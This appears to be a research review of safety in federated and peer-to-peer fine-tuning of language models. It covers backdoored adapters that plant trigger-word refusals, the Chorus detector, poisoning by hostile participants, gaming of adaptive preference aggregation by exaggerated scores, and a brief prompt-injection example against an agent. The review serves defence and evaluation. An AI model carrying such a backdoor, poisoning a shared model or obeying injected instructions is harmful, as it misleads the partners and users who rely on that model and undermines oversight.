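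A good score on AdvBench after the server repairs the merged model doesn't guarantee that the repair was complete. Refusals that a hostile participant has trained into the model are especially easy to overlook because most safety tests count a refusal as a success. If a shared medical model refused questions about one group of patients, AdvBench would not reveal it. Each hospital could test for this by asking its own ordinary questions, changing only the kind of patient, and comparing how often the model refuses.

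### Screening by behaviour, without a server

Peer-to-peer training has no server to repair the model, so the participants have to screen one another's adapters. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) studied hidden refusals, where the model refuses prompts that contain a particular word but answers others normally. They point out that such a model can be mistaken for a cautious one.

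In one simulation, 16 participants each exchanged adapters with three neighbours over 24 rounds, and one participant was hostile. Without a defence, the hostile participant's neighbours ended up with models that refused between 48 and 63 per cent of prompts containing a particular word, although none of them had trained on such examples. Participants who merged the harmful adapter passed part of the behaviour on. In one setting, the refusal rate stayed normal for about the first twelve rounds and then climbed steeply, so early tests would not have revealed the problem.

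Their defence, Chorus, judges an adapter by what it does. The receiver attaches the adapter to its own copy of the frozen model and runs two tests before merging:

1. The receiver writes prompts that include an example of a refusal linked to an arbitrary word. An adapter with a hidden refusal copies the example more readily than a clean one. If it refuses more than 25 per cent of the prompts, the receiver flags it. All the receivers of that adapter share their scores, and a majority decides.
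2. The receivers collect refusal sentences that the adapter produces without such an example. Each receiver then measures how much more likely a sentence becomes when the prompt demonstrates it.

The second test works because a model that has memorised a sentence has little left to learn from a demonstration. The receiver $i$ compares the neighbour's adapter $\theta_j$ with its own adapter $\theta_i$ by the ratio

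$$r_j(y) = \frac{\Delta(\theta_j, y)}{\Delta(\theta_i, y)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average rise in the log-probability of each token in sentence $y$. If the demonstration raises it by 2.0 for the receiver's own adapter and by 0.1 for the neighbour's, the ratio is 0.05, which suggests that the neighbour's adapter already knew the sentence. For a clean adapter, the ratio would be close to 1. The receiver first discards stock phrases that its own adapter also knows well.

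Participants reject an adapter that fails either test. They stop merging adapters from a neighbour that fails repeatedly, but occasionally retest it in case they were wrong. Biswas and colleagues compared Chorus with AlignIns, an older detector that looks for unusual weights. All figures are percentages.

| Model and data | Hidden refusals, no defence | Hidden refusals, AlignIns | Hidden refusals, Chorus | Honest adapters rejected, AlignIns | Honest adapters rejected, Chorus |
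|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 48.2 | 23.0 | 1.9 | 37.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 53.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 34.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 62.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 35.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 60.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 35.7 | 4.7 |

Chorus rejected every adapter from the hostile participant, and the remaining refusals were about as frequent as under an ideal defence that knew who was hostile. It needed both of its tests to do this, because on Llama 2 with Alpaca the first alone missed about 10 per cent of the hostile participant's adapters and the second about 8 per cent, mostly in different rounds.

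The comparison with Chorus is somewhat unfair to AlignIns, which also stopped nearly all hidden refusals in three of the four settings. AlignIns had a high rate of false rejections largely because Biswas and colleagues adapted it so that each participant, with only three neighbours, had to reject one adapter in every round.

The tests add only 404 bytes to each adapter of about 80 megabytes, but they make training take three to four times as long, because each participant has to generate text with every adapter it receives. A hospital with its own server might accept this. Chorus also needs a majority of each participant's neighbours to be honest, so a participant with three neighbours can tolerate at most one hostile neighbour. Both tests check for refusals, so they would need changes to detect an adapter that gives harmful answers.

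## Who sets the rules and answers for a jointly trained model?

Suppose a hospital, a bank and a software firm train one model together. All three agree that it should never help anyone build a bomb. But each also wants answers to some questions that the other two would rather it refused:

| Request | Hospital | Bank | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What dose of this painkiller is lethal? | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
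| How do criminals hide stolen money in shell companies? | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
| Write a program that exploits this security flaw | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |

The hospital's poison unit most needs the first answer, the bank's fraud team the second, and the firm's security testers the third. If the partners voted on each request, the model would refuse all three.

The conflict could also go unnoticed. The bank probably has no training examples about security flaws, so its updates would not discourage the model from writing exploits. If only the software firm trains on such requests, the shared model will follow that firm's preference for every partner. The server's operator cannot read the examples, so to find the conflict, the partners would have to compare their policies in writing before training starts.

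### One policy from the server

The simplest solution is for whoever runs the server to write one policy for everyone. When training runs across phones, the company behind the app already does this. With a single policy, all participants filter their data by the same criteria, and one set of tests shows whether the model follows the policy. The server can enforce part of the policy alone by training the merged model on the server's own examples after every round, as Noh and Baek's server did.

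A shared policy disadvantages participants with specialist needs. If it forbids information about lethal doses, the filter deletes examples from a hospital's poison unit, and the server's training makes the model even more likely to refuse. The hospital could leave, but then the other participants would lose the rest of its data. The server's operator also gains power over its partners, who may be competitors.

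### A shared minimum with local additions

The partners could instead agree on a short list of requests that every copy must refuse, and let each partner add its own rules. How well this works depends on what goes on the list.

If the list contains only what all three partners want refused, the shared model may answer every request in the table, and the bank can block questions about painkillers and exploits with a filter on its own system. If the list contains everything that any partner wants refused, the hospital would have to retrain its copy to answer questions about doses, which could weaken its other refusals too. The short list is more practical because a filter can add a refusal but cannot make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. Its drawback is that the bank's copy can still write exploits if someone switches the filter off.

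Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its own models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the document explains why Claude should act in certain ways instead of listing simple principles. Anthropic says it wrote the constitution for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on topics such as medical advice and cybersecurity requests, but these should never conflict with the constitution.

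So even a company that controls all its models does not apply the same text to all of them. But Anthropic writes both the constitution and the guidelines, so it can settle any conflict between them itself. The hospital, bank and software firm would have to negotiate the shared list, and none of them could enforce it on another's copy of the model.

They could at least start from an existing text. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic released its constitution for Claude under a licence that lets anyone use it for free. Anthropic also includes the text in Claude's training data and has its models generate more training examples from it. A server could do the same with an edited version.

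### What averaging does to a disagreement

In federated DPO, each participant trains on its own pairs of answers and the server averages the results, which automatically combines the participants' preferences. In *Vision Paper*, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) write the overall loss as an average weighted by each participant's number of pairs. This formula makes it possible to work out what happens when two participants disagree.

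Suppose the hospital and the bank both hold pairs with the same two answers to the question about the lethal dose. The hospital prefers the full answer and the bank prefers the refusal. If a share $p$ of all these pairs favours the full answer, the averaged loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\text{odds after training}}{\text{odds before training}} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The odds are the probability of the full answer divided by that of the refusal, and $\beta$ is the DPO setting that holds the model close to its reference. If each side has half of the pairs, the ratio is 1, so the two preferences cancel and the model keeps the behaviour its original developer trained into it. If the hospital has two thirds of the pairs and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. Real training would usually stop well before this point, but the participant with more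 data on a subject would still have the advantage.

Jiang and colleagues describe a similar stalemate between two participants with opposite preferences. They blame it on "reference drift", in which participants compare the model with different reference models, and say it would not occur if the references were the same. The formula shows that the stalemate would occur even with identical references. The server can keep everyone's reference model the same, as they propose, but this does not settle a real disagreement.

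### Combining scores instead of weights

A group at the University of California, Irvine, has tested other ways of combining preferences. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) used federated training to build a small model that predicts how a group of people would answer a survey question. Their data came from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. On groups left out of training, the model's alignment score was about 4 per cent higher than that of a version trained on pooled data, and it treated the groups about as equally as that version did.

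Srewa and colleagues also report that federated training converged 46 per cent faster, after 634 rounds instead of 1,180 passes. However, each round included six local passes, so federated training saved rounds of communication but needed about three times as many passes in total.

The predictor does not write answers itself, but it can help to train a model that does:

1. The server's language model estimates what share of people would choose each answer to a survey question.
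2. Each group uses its predictor to score how close the estimate is to its own opinions.
3. The groups send only these scores to the server.
4. The server combines the scores into one reward and trains the language model by reinforcement learning.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four rules for step 4 on a model with about 2 billion weights. The server used the average score, the lowest, the highest, or an adaptive mixture that favours groups the model has served badly so far. The differences were often small. When the model ranked the possible answers, the average score was 0.61 under the adaptive rule and 0.58 under plain averaging. But the worst-served country did slightly better under plain averaging, with 0.47 against 0.45.

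Srewa and colleagues write that the adaptive rule was best for the worst-served group in this test, but the figures they quote match the averages in their table. They acknowledge that the preferences in the survey data may be relatively easy to reconcile and that more strongly conflicting ones would be a harder test.

Their later work found larger gains. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, gave each group $g$ the weight

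$$\alpha_g = \frac{\exp\big((1-h_g)/0.1\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((1-h_j)/0.1\big)}$$

where $h_g$ is a running average of the group's past scores. If the hospital, bank and software firm have averages of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are about 4, 11 and 84 per cent. Across three models with 0.6 to 3 billion weights, the worst-served group scored up to 28 per cent higher than with plain averaging. The rule did not always win. In one test with the smallest model, using the lowest score gave a better average result, 0.823 compared with 0.780.

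These experiments measured agreement with opinion surveys, and the targets were the predictor's estimates of each group's opinions, not the actual survey results. None of them tested refusals. The worked case shows why refusals may be harder to reconcile. Suppose the partners score three possible replies to the question about the lethal dose:

| Reply | Hospital | Bank | Software firm | Average | Lowest |
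|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| General safety advice without figures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

Averaging favours the refusal, while using the lowest score favours the vague advice, which is of little use to a poison unit. The adaptive rule does not help the hospital either. Each partner is outvoted on one of the three requests, so they all have equal running averages and therefore equal weights. The rule can give more weight to a partner that does badly overall, but not to one that does badly only on the subject it cares about most.

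The adaptive rule also rewards exaggeration. If the software firm scored almost every answer near zero and its running average fell to 0.1, its weight would rise to 99.9 per cent. It could then give higher scores only to the answers it wanted. The server can't check the scores because they depend on private data.

Partners could avoid some of these problems by combining written principles instead of scores. They would see their disagreements before training and could write exceptions, such as allowing the model to discuss lethal doses when the software around it identifies the user as a clinician. Srewa and colleagues did not test this approach in their three papers. It would require a model that reliably follows such exceptions, and every partner would have to guard against false claims about who is asking.

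### Separate adapters or filters

Each partner could also keep a private adapter that it never sends to the server. The shared adapter would learn general skills and the agreed refusals, while the private one would learn which requests its owner wants answered or refused. The hospital's copy would then answer questions about lethal doses without making the bank's copy less cautious.

But a private adapter can undo refusals the shared one has learned. Jiang and colleagues list how to enforce safety rules on everyone when each participant has its own preference adapter as an open question. The partners would also have three different models to test. A partner with few examples of its own might end up with unreliable refusals because it would no longer benefit from the others' data on the subject.

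Separate filters are easier to maintain, especially those that take a written policy as input. They work well for the bank, which wants the model to refuse more requests, but not for the hospital, which wants it to answer more.

| Arrangement | What the partners gain | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| One policy from the server | One set of criteria for filtering and testing | Partners with specialist needs |
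| Shared minimum with local additions | Agreement on the worst harms and freedom on the rest | Partners that want stricter rules and depend on a filter for them |
| Combined preferences | Everyone influences the model | Outvoted partners, or honest ones if others exaggerate |
| Separate adapters | Each partner gets its own policy | Partners with little data of their own |

For the hospital, bank and software firm, a short set of shared minimum rules with local filters looks the most practical. A partner would have to train a private adapter only if it needed answers the shared model won't give, and it could test that one model especially carefully.

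### The case for decentralised alignment

Jiang and colleagues argue that federated and peer-to-peer training should become the normal way to train models on human preferences. They say that privacy law makes it risky to collect these preferences centrally, and that the people who now supply them are too often English-speaking, Western and well off. A rural hospital in Kenya or a legal clinic in Bangladesh could contribute to a shared model without giving up its data.

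The privacy argument is reasonable, although they concede that compliance depends on how each system works. The argument about representation holds only if the group also chooses fairer weights. Their formula weights each participant by the number of pairs it holds, so the rural hospital would have little influence beside a large one.

They also argue that joint training is more robust because a hostile participant can influence only its own contribution. But in Ye and colleagues' experiments, three hostile participants in ten were enough to make the shared model far less safe, and robust aggregation restored little of the lost safety.

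Jiang and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an attacker who spreads medical misinformation and a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions may send the server similar updates. The researchers know of no method that can tell the two apart. A group that screens out unusual updates may therefore exclude a partner for its views. In the worked case, the software firm's exploit-writing examples could easily look like an attack.

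Their experiment is too small to settle any of this, and they present it only as a demonstration. They trained a model with 16 million weights on 120 preference pairs, divided among five simulated participants. The model trained on pooled data ranked the right answer higher in about 67 per cent of test pairs, and every distributed version did worse. In the peer-to-peer runs, their method for keeping reference models similar led to a higher loss than leaving the references alone. The loss may be a misleading measure here, because it returns to about 0.69 whenever the model and its reference become identical, however much the model has learned.

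### Who can check that a participant ran the filter?

Partners cannot tell from an update whether its sender filtered the data. A contract could give an outside auditor access to each partner's training files, so the partners would not have to show them to one another. The auditor would rerun the agreed filter and count the examples that the partner should have removed.

A partner could still show the auditor one file and train on another. To make this harder, it could record a digital fingerprint of its filtered file before training, in a log that nobody can alter. The auditor could then confirm that the file had not changed since, but not that the partner had trained on it.

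Cryptography may eventually give stronger proof. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) proposes a protocol that checks a jointly trained model for unfair treatment of groups and keeps a permanent record of the checks, without collecting the data in one place. The paper estimates that current hardware could handle up to about 100 institutions. But the protocol doesn't check whether a participant ran a safety filter. To prove that, a participant would have to show that a particular filter had processed every example and that its model update came only from examples that passed. For a filter with 8 billion weights, such a proof would probably take a very large amount of computation.

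### Who tests the model, and who can withdraw it?

The server's operator can test the merged model on public harmful prompts, but the partners have to run the tests on their own subjects. They could also write a joint test for the points they disagree on, such as the three requests in the table, and state the expected answer for each copy. Ideally, someone outside the group should run the final test, since a partner that wants to start using the model has a reason to accept a poor result.

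Peer-to-peer training has no operator. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves no one to ensure safety, remove hostile participants or keep records. They suggest admitting only identified institutions and having a few of them act as auditors. A fully serverless system remains their ideal, but they describe an accountable, nearly decentralised one as the practical target.

Withdrawing a faulty model is harder still, because the server's operator can stop sending it out but can't delete the copies that partners already have. A contract can require partners to stop using a version, delete it and confirm the deletion in writing. But a partner that has spent months adapting its copy may be reluctant to comply, and one that has left the group may be hard to reach.

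The operator can make compliance easier by offering a replacement. If the operator keeps the shared adapter from every round, the group can go back to the last version that passed its tests. The adapters in the experiments with Chorus were about 80 megabytes each, so storing 50 rounds of them would need only about 4 gigabytes.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. The main duties fall on the "provider", the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

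A provider must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

When a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, although the provider may be the consortium itself. An unofficial summary, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, adds that this depends on the facts and the contracts. In federated training, the coordinator would probably be whoever runs the server. *Worldwide Federated Training of Language Models* (2024) noted the duty to summarise the training content. The server's operator has never seen that content, so each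 participant would have to summarise its own share.

Most groups will fine-tune an existing model. A party that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the modifier cannot find or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk.

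Fine-tuning seldom comes close to either threshold. In Noh and Baek's simulation, the participants processed about 100,000 examples with a model of 8 billion weights. At an assumed 500 tokens per example and the usual six operations per weight per token, that is about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations. The lower threshold is about 14,000 times higher. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

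A group that does cross the threshold only has to document its changes, apply a copyright policy to the new data and summarise that data. It also has to assess and reduce systemic risk, but only if the original model had such risk. So a hospital, a bank and a software firm that fine-tuned an ordinary open model could remove most of its refusals without taking on any of these duties. The Act's separate rules for AI systems, including high-risk ones, may still apply to what each partner builds with the model.

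The guidelines' passages on providers and modifiers do not mention federated training, and several points remain unclear:

- **Computation.** The guidelines do not say whether to add up the computation of all participants or treat each as a separate modifier. Twenty hospitals might cross the threshold together but not individually.
- **Control of the weights.** The European Commission says this may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. In federated training, every participant controls a copy.
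- **Placing on the market.** The examples include copying a model onto a customer's own machines, but participants are not exactly customers. They also include internal use that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights. A hospital that used a general-purpose model to help treat patients might therefore place it on the market without ever selling it.

Releasing the model as open source would reduce a provider's duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The provider would no longer have to supply technical documentation, but would still need the copyright policy and the summary of training content. The reduction applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, so the group could not realistically withdraw it after release.

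The guidelines show how the European Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also do not cover liability. If the shared model gave a patient a dangerous dose, other laws would determine who had to pay compensation, and the partners would need a contract to settle how to split it.

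## How far can the experiments be trusted as evidence about real deployments?

Organisations that train a model together would be relying on safety methods that researchers have tested almost entirely in simulations. The main studies compare one simulated federated run with another. These comparisons can show that a method helps, but not how much of the benefit it gives a company training alone remains when several train together.

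### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would train the same model on the same examples twice, once centrally on the pooled data and once jointly. It would do both with and without the safety method. If $S$ is the safety rate, the share of the benefit that carries over is

$$T = \frac{S_{\text{joint, with}} - S_{\text{joint, without}}}{S_{\text{central, with}} - S_{\text{central, without}}}$$

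Suppose a filter raises the safety rate from 70 to 85 per cent in central training and from 72 to 81 per cent in joint training. The gains are 15 and 9 points, so $T$ is 0.6 and joint training keeps 60 per cent of the filter's benefit. The researchers would also have to repeat every run with several random seeds and give the participants different kinds of data, as they would have in a real deployment.

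It is hard to match the amount of training between a joint run and a central one. In Noh and Baek's simulation, the participants took 6,250 training steps in total, but five of them worked in parallel, so the shared model went through 1,250 steps in sequence. A central run could match either number. The longer run would probably move the model further from its original behaviour, so researchers should report central runs of both lengths. Otherwise they might mistake the effect of longer training for an effect of joint training.

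None of the four main studies meets these conditions:

| Study | Central run for comparison | Repeated runs | Differences between honest participants' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noh and Baek | None | None | Almost none, random split |
| Zhu and colleagues | None | None | Not described |
| Ye and colleagues | None in the main results | None in the main results | One source, except in a test with several |
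| *Safe-FedLLM* | None | Apparently by accident | One source |

*FedDetox* claims in its abstract to achieve safety "comparable to centralized baselines", but it reports no results for a centrally trained model. Zhu and colleagues compare their method with the original model and with federated training on clean data. They conclude only that FedDetox comes close to the clean-data run, and the AdvBench results support this narrower claim.

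The comparison may be missing partly because three of the four studies built on the same software, OpenFedLLM. Ye and colleagues designed its original experiments to show that participants gain by joining, so they compared federated training with one participant training alone. On the general knowledge test MMLU, for example, FedAvg scored 45.1 per cent and the lone participant 38.7. That difference is a good reason to join a group, but it doesn't measure what the group loses by not pooling its data.

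Computing time is a weak reason for leaving out the central run. Noh and Baek's FedAvg simulation took 140 minutes on four data-centre graphics processors, and the server's constitutional AI training added 160 minutes. A fuller test could run joint training with and without constitutional AI, on evenly and unevenly split data, five times for each combination, and add five central runs with constitutional AI and five without. If the central runs took as long as the simulated ones, the test would take about 110 hours, plus the time to score the answers.

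*An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared central and joint training for three models that control robots. On the original tasks, the jointly trained version of one model matched the central version, while the other two fell 5.75 and 14.75 points short. When the researchers changed the tasks, for example by swapping the positions of objects, those gaps shrank to 0.12 and 4.38 points, and the first model's joint version scored 4.13 points higher than its central version. The paper suggests that the central model was free to memorise the layouts it had trained on.

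The study measured task success, not safety, but it shows that the drop in performance from joint training can depend heavily on the model and the test. A safety method that works well on a centrally trained model could therefore lose none of its effectiveness or a great deal of it in joint training.

### How much of the lost safety came back

Without central runs, the studies still allow a rougher comparison. The recovered share is the safety a method regains divided by the safety lost without it:

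$$R = \frac{S_{\text{protected}} - S_{\text{damaged}}}{S_{\text{reference}} - S_{\text{damaged}}}$$

The table applies this to AdvBench. All figures are percentages. For FedDetox, the safety rate is 100 minus the attack success rate.

| Method | Reference | Damaged | Protected | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noh and Baek, filter with FedAvg | 99.6 | 72.5 | 81.2 | 32 |
| Noh and Baek, constitutional AI with FedAvg | 99.6 | 72.5 | 96.2 | 87 |
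| Zhu and colleagues, deleting flagged examples | 89.2 | 69.2 | 74.4 | 26 |
| Zhu and colleagues, replacing their answers | 89.2 | 69.2 | 86.0 | 84 |
| *Safe-FedLLM*, second adapter, Llama | 90.8 | 51.7 | 91.9 | 103 |

The table supports comparisons within a study but can't be used to rank methods from different studies, partly because the rows use different references. The first four rows are measured against the original model, and the last against a federated run without hostile participants.

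The choice of reference can greatly change the recovered share. Noh and Baek could, for example, have also trained a model on only the acceptable responses. If that model's safety rate had been 85 per cent, using it as the reference would have raised the filter's recovered share from 32 to 70 per cent and constitutional AI's from 87 to 190 per cent.

The three studies also test their methods against different threats, and only *Safe-FedLLM* simulates deliberate attackers. Excluding three hostile participants out of ten leaves the other seven's data untouched, whereas filtering is harder when 30 per cent of every participant's data is harmful.

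The share of the lost score that a single method recovers varies with the data and the test. The second-adapter version of *Safe-FedLLM* recovered between 85 and 105 per cent with Llama, depending on which honest and harmful datasets the participants used. FedDetox recovered 160 per cent on the TAP jailbreaks but only 38 per cent on TruthfulQA.

The formula for the recovered share does not work when harmful training does not make a model less safe. On the DAN jailbreaks, harmful training made Zhu and colleagues' model slightly safer, so there was no lost safety to recover. They also trained a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had never learned to refuse. Its attack success rate was 62.8 per cent at the start, 58.7 per cent after training on the harmful mixture, and 15.8 per cent with FedDetox. The formula would give a recovered share of about minus 1,000 per cent, although FedDetox cut the rate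 by 43 points compared with training without it. For such a model, the attack success rate itself is more useful.

### Phrase matching and judge models disagree

The safety rate also depends on how the answers are scored. In *Safe-FedLLM*, a Llama model trained on WildChat with no hostile participants had a safety rate of 84.81 per cent (441 of 520 answers) by phrase matching, but only 53.85 per cent (280 answers) by MD-Judge, the language model that labels answers. For Qwen trained on the same conversations, the two measures nearly agreed, at 97.31 and 95.00 per cent.

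A fixed correction wouldn't solve this, because the two scores can also differ in the opposite direction. Ye and colleagues report both scores for their repaired models. The table shows the safety rates, in per cent, when the honest participants' data consisted of WildChat conversations and the hostile participants used public harmful data.

| | Phrase matching | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| No hostile participants | 79.0 | 43.3 |
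| Three hostile, no repair | 38.7 | 12.3 |
| Repair with existing safety data | 57.3 | 17.5 |
| Repair with the model's own answers | 51.5 | 57.7 |

A group using phrase matching would choose the existing safety data, while one using the judge would choose the model's own answers by a wide margin. The recovered share for the second repair is 32 per cent by phrase matching and 147 per cent by the judge.

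Changes in the model's style may explain why phrase matching and the judge disagree. Phrase matching can count an answer as safe when it apologises and then complies, and can miss a refusal in unusual words. The first error may explain the high WildChat scores, since those conversations come from a commercial assistant and the model could have learned its polite phrases without its refusals. The second could explain why a model that had learned to write its own safe answers did worse by phrase matching than by the judge.

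Noh and Baek used only phrase matching on AdvBench, so their score of 96.2 per cent with constitutional AI might be different with a judge. Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they decided whether an attack had succeeded.

Judge models make mistakes too. Fraser and colleagues used one whose agreement with human labels was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also found that a response can fulfil a harmful request without being harmful itself. When a user asked for insults to use against a relative, one model produced a gloomy remark about the economy. The judge counted this as fulfilling the request, although a separate toxicity score indicated that the text was almost harmless.

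A practical check would be for people to read the answers on which the two measures disagree. The WildChat example had at least 161 such answers, which two people could read in a day.

### Small differences and lucky runs

One AdvBench prompt is worth about 0.2 points, enough to account for the gap between Noh and Baek's 96.2 per cent with constitutional AI and 96.3 per cent with the filter added. If the prompts are a random sample of similar requests, the standard error of a safety rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts is

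$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95 per cent margin of error, about twice the standard error, is 1.6 points for a score of 96.2 per cent and 3.8 points for a score of 72.5 per cent. The margin would be wider if many of the prompts were near-copies of one another, because they would then provide less independent evidence.

The filter's gain of 8.7 points with FedAvg is larger than sampling error alone would usually produce, but its size is uncertain. If the errors in the three scores are independent, the share the filter recovered could be anywhere from about 15 to 45 per cent. This rough calculation accounts only for the choice of prompts, not for variation between training runs.

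HHH provides even weaker evidence. A model that guessed the answers to its 438 questions would usually score between 45 and 55 per cent, and Noh and Baek's unprotected and filtered models all scored within that range. HHH would not show any further damage to these models, because a model can hardly do worse than guessing. Even the original model scored only 60.0 per cent, perhaps because of the way the test presented the replies.

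Repeating a run would show how much luck affects the results. *Safe-FedLLM* seems to include a few accidental repeats. The choice of harmful dataset should make no difference when no participants are hostile, yet the paper lists two results for each honest dataset. For Llama with WildChat, they are 84.81 and 82.31 per cent, a gap of 13 prompts. The other three pairs differ by one or two prompts. The second adapter's recovered share of 103 per cent came from a lead of six prompts over training without hostile participants. That lead is smaller than the 13-prompt gap, so it is no evidence that the defence made the model safer than an honest group would have.

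*Safe-FedLLM* gave all participants the same initial adapter weights to reduce randomness, so fully independent runs might vary more. In Fraser and colleagues' single-party experiment, two Llama seeds differed by nine points, so a single run may be misleading. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh five runs of one model against single runs of five models. The five runs of one model would be more useful to a group choosing between two methods with similar scores.

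Sampling error and the variation seen between seeds are far too small to explain the largest effects. Harmful data lowered the safety rate by 27 points in Noh and Baek's simulation and by 39 points in the *Safe-FedLLM* experiment with Llama.

### Participants who really differ

Noh and Baek divided their data at random, so almost every participant would have had between 270 and 330 harmful responses out of 1,000. The number would vary much more among real participants. Suppose six of the 20 had held all 6,000 harmful responses and the other 14 had held none. With five participants per round, about one round in eight would include none of the six, and about one in eight would include at least three of them, a majority.

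The filter would also work differently. At its measured error rates, each of the six would keep about 260 examples, all harmful, while each of the others would keep about 760 good ones. FedAvg would then give each of the six about a third of an ordinary participant's weight. That would limit the damage in most rounds, but not in a round where they formed a majority. The experiments with hostile participants concentrate the harmful data in this way, but their honest participants mostly get their conversations from the same source.

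A standard way to simulate uneven data is to divide it among participants using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions. Lower values of its setting $\alpha$ make the mixtures more uneven. *AlignFed* (2026) split each dataset among 50 participants with $\alpha$ set to 0.5. At this setting, if there were only two subjects and the distribution set each participant's mixture, about two in five participants would have more than 90 per cent of their data on one subject.

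*AlignFed* tested two 8-billion-weight models and let participants send their updates at different times, which is also more realistic than waiting for everyone. But its experiments measured training speed, robustness to late updates and task performance, not safety. Anyone with the safety datasets could split them the same way.

### Scale, privacy protection and agents

Zhu and colleagues designed FedDetox for phones but simulated ten participants, each of which took part in about 20 of the 100 rounds. The simulation is closer to a small group of organisations than to real training across devices, where a phone would probably take part only once. It is therefore hard to predict from the simulation how well a filter would work in that setting.

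The models in the four main studies have between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. This reflects the state of the field, since Jiang and colleagues say federated instruction tuning has been demonstrated on models with up to several billion weights. Larger models might answer harmful requests more competently, so the failures that remain at a 96 per cent safety rate could be more dangerous than those of a small model.

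Real groups would probably also use privacy protections that the safety experiments leave out. Jiang and colleagues note that differential privacy for language models has been studied mainly in ordinary supervised training, and warn that the noise it adds may harm alignment disproportionately. None of the four main studies reports adding such noise. A hospital that needed differential privacy for legal reasons could not assume that the published safety rates would still apply.

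The four studies also leave out agents, since they test written answers to prompts. An agent could refuse every AdvBench request and still delete a patient's record because of an instruction hidden in an email. Yu and colleagues partly fill this gap with their jointly trained detector for groups of agents. In a test where detectors had to stop attacks as the agents worked, those that participants had trained alone let an average of 31.7 per cent of attacks succeed, and one trained on pooled data let 26.2 per cent succeed. The jointly trained detector let fewer attacks succeed than either and interfered less with the agents' work. When it was allowed to block no more than 5 per cent of harmless traffic, it reduced performance by at most 4.2 points across six kinds of task.

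This comes closer to a fair test than the four main studies, because it includes central training and participants with different data. But the detector only monitors agents that other developers have already trained. Nobody has yet shown how an agent behaves when its language model was jointly trained on partly harmful data.

There appears to be no published safety study of a language model in live federated use. Live systems would differ from simulations, in which participants run the prescribed software and attackers keep the same data throughout. Some participants would run outdated filters, and attackers could change their data after learning how the server screens updates. The first groups to use these methods could reduce the uncertainty by publishing their safety rates every few rounds, along with any harmful answers that users report later.
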